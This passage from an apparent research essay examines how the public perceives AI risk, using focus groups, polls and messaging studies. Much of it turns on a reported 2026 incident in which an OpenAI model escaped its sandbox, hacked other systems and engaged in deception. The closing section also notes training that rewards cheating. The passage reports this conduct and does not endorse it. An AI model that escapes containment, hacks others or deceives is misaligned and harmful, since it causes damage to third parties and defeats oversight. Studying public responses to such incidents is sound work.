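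No published experiment seems to have measured whether people see AI as a mirror and then shown them evidence that a model pursues its own goals. Hou and colleagues came closest, because their text on AI's dangers included the blackmail tests, but they did not ask where readers thought the models' behaviour came from. Researchers therefore don't know how often people explain such evidence away, or whether people who see AI as a mirror do so more than others. An experiment could measure the belief, give half of the participants an account of the break-in and then ask everyone what an AI system might do next. If the account changed believers' predictions less than other people's, the belief would probably be leading them to discount the evidence.

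### A real example in place of a warning

The closest evidence on how people react to the break-in comes from Engagious, a message-testing firm. It held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July 2026 and on 13 and 20 August. Participants took dial tests, turning a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

In July, the script's argument for worrying about catastrophic risks was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

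Between the rounds, the full extent of the break-in became public. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a simple account of an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (an isolated test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the account had a "sizable persuasive effect", and risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real to both conservatives and liberals.

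The August message began with problems people already knew, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and threats to privacy. The break-in followed as an emerging problem. Only then did the script turn to the future, when people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI might threaten humanity by itself. It ended with six policies:

- tests of AI systems by the US Department of Energy
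- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Participants in the July round had already supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A representative survey from the spring similarly found that even optimists often want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 83% of people who expected AI's impact on the United States to be very negative said that the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

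The groups differed over details. Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". They worried more than liberals that China would get hold of chips, and some of the men feared that rules would bind only the United States. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

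The account of the break-in also reminded participants of films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. They used the films to picture a danger that now seemed real. Someone who sees AI as a mirror might instead mention the same films to explain why the agents misbehaved, and feel reassured. The script may have prompted participants' film comparisons, though, because the August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

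Adding the break-in was one of at least three changes to the script. Engagious also removed the executives and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not worked well because users did not think it applied to them, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. Either of these other changes could have made the message more persuasive, though removing the executives would have helped only if conservatives disliked them. The shift cannot be credited to the break-in alone, because the summary describes no comparison group that heard the August script without it. The summary also gives no sample size.

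The tests also show little about how people defend an existing belief. Participants heard about the break-in from a script that presented it as a model's escape, and they had little time to find another explanation. Engagious tested an opposing script, but the arguments it lists from that script are promises of better health, more food and a stronger economy. In a harder test, participants would also have heard that the agents were copying hackers, or that OpenAI had told them to hack. If the escape account still persuaded them, that would be better evidence that it can change how people see AI.

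### Polls before and after the break-in

Polls should show whether the break-in changed many people's minds, but they are hard to compare because small differences in wording have large effects. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys based on random samples. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the negative share ranged from 39% to 57%.

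The 18-point difference between two surveys taken before and after the break-in could easily mislead readers about how much opinion changed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of people surveyed in May thought AI did more harm than good, while ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% called it bad for society in October. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, whereas almost everyone in the ABC News poll chose between good and bad.

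The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better baseline. It compares a survey of 1,330 people in February and March with one of 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took both. The second survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. The share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 41.9% in the first survey and 39.5% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. So general expectations were stable before the incident, although views on a concrete local question changed within four months.

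For the autumn, the comparison has to rely on other pollsters. Quinnipiac University allows the best comparison because it asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Other questions allow rougher comparisons. YouGov (2026) found in a poll that ended on 1 June that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported a similar result from AP-NORC in October. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026.

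| View | Before the break-in | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is advancing or developing too fast | 65% (May and June 2026) | 64% (October 2026) |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

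Only the liberals' answers changed much, and because the two polls were three years apart, some of that rise may have come long before the break-in. YouGov (2025) found that the share of all Americans concerned that AI would end the human race had already grown from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025.

Other measures of concern about AI had also risen before July 2026. In May, 39% of respondents told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in June, up from 39% in 2024. The figure for all adults was 52%, the same as in 2023. An autumn poll that found more worry among young people might only reflect this earlier trend.

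Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought in September, after the break-in, that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the monthly question was first asked in March. The margin of error is 3 points, so the rise since August may be chance. There was also other news that month, including a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over the danger to humanity. In the same poll, 69% had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, but they had not necessarily heard of the break-in.

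In the autumn, conservatives worried less than liberals about the worst outcomes. ABC News found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", may have influenced Republicans. The conservatives in the focus groups heard about the break-in by itself, whereas people outside the groups either missed the story or heard it along with arguments about whom to believe.

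### Fear of the machine and fear of its users

A few of the autumn polls come closer to asking whether AI has aims. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But in a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

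People who see AI as a mirror or a tool would presumably choose the human users, but somebody who thinks AI has aims might also choose them, expecting criminals to do more damage for now. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many people see AI as a mirror. They do show that, two months after the break-in, a third of Americans were more worried about the agents than about the people using them. Without an earlier poll with the same question, nobody can tell whether the break-in raised that share.

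Wording matters just as much for the most extreme risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 33% in the ABC News poll saw a high risk of extinction. These answers are compatible, because people can be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share reported for any harm. Hacking is the harm closest to what happened at Hugging Face, but again there is no earlier figure for comparison.

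### Everyday harms and catastrophes

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talking about everyday harms mobilises people better, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. An AI takeover has never happened, so accepting the risk feels like a leap of faith.

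To test this, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Every participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. A simple way to score a message is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

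Each message appeared about 3,540 times on average. If people chose a message as the most compelling 1,100 times and as the least compelling 700 times (invented figures), its score would be about 0.11. A score of zero would mean that people chose it as the most compelling as often as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Weapons of mass destruction scored better, so the size of a catastrophe cannot be what puts people off. These weapons have killed people before, which makes the danger easier to imagine.

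The ranking supports campaigners who start with jobs and children. However, the method only compares messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. It also did not measure whether anybody acted. In focus groups, the researchers found that people cared about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a stake in which strategy people adopt, though they share the aim of reducing extreme risks.

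Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for their ranking suggests that it could change. They point out that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides linked to AI appeared in August 2025. The break-in, which happened after they tested their messages, gave people an example of AI agents acting outside human control. Engagious got its result by combining both approaches in a script that began with everyday harms and used a real incident to introduce future ones.

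Trippenbach and colleagues expect that a public mobilised over jobs and children will also demand measures against extreme risks. The focus groups offer some support, because participants wanted a kill switch even though they did not fear a catastrophe. But people can easily approve of a kill switch when nobody mentions what it would cost. Someone who joined a campaign to protect jobs might accept money for retraining and lose interest in the campaign's other demands. The evidence therefore better supports the everyday approach as a way to get people's attention than as a way to get safeguards against model-originated goals.

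### Holding the company responsible

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. People who think AI reflects its makers can welcome the suit because it places responsibility on the company, and those who see AI as a tool can treat the agents as a dangerous product.

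Someone who sees an AI as an agent can also support holding its developer responsible. The owner of a dog that bites may have to pay for the injury even though the dog decided to bite. Carro and Lagnado found that people could blame both an AI system and a developer who had neglected security tests.

The belief that AI adds nothing of its own makes it harder to argue that the attack was foreseeable. If an AI system only gives back what people put in, a company might not expect the system to attack a business that nobody had mentioned. A company that knows its training can reward cheating has more reason to expect trouble when it gives agents impossible tasks and turns off safeguards.
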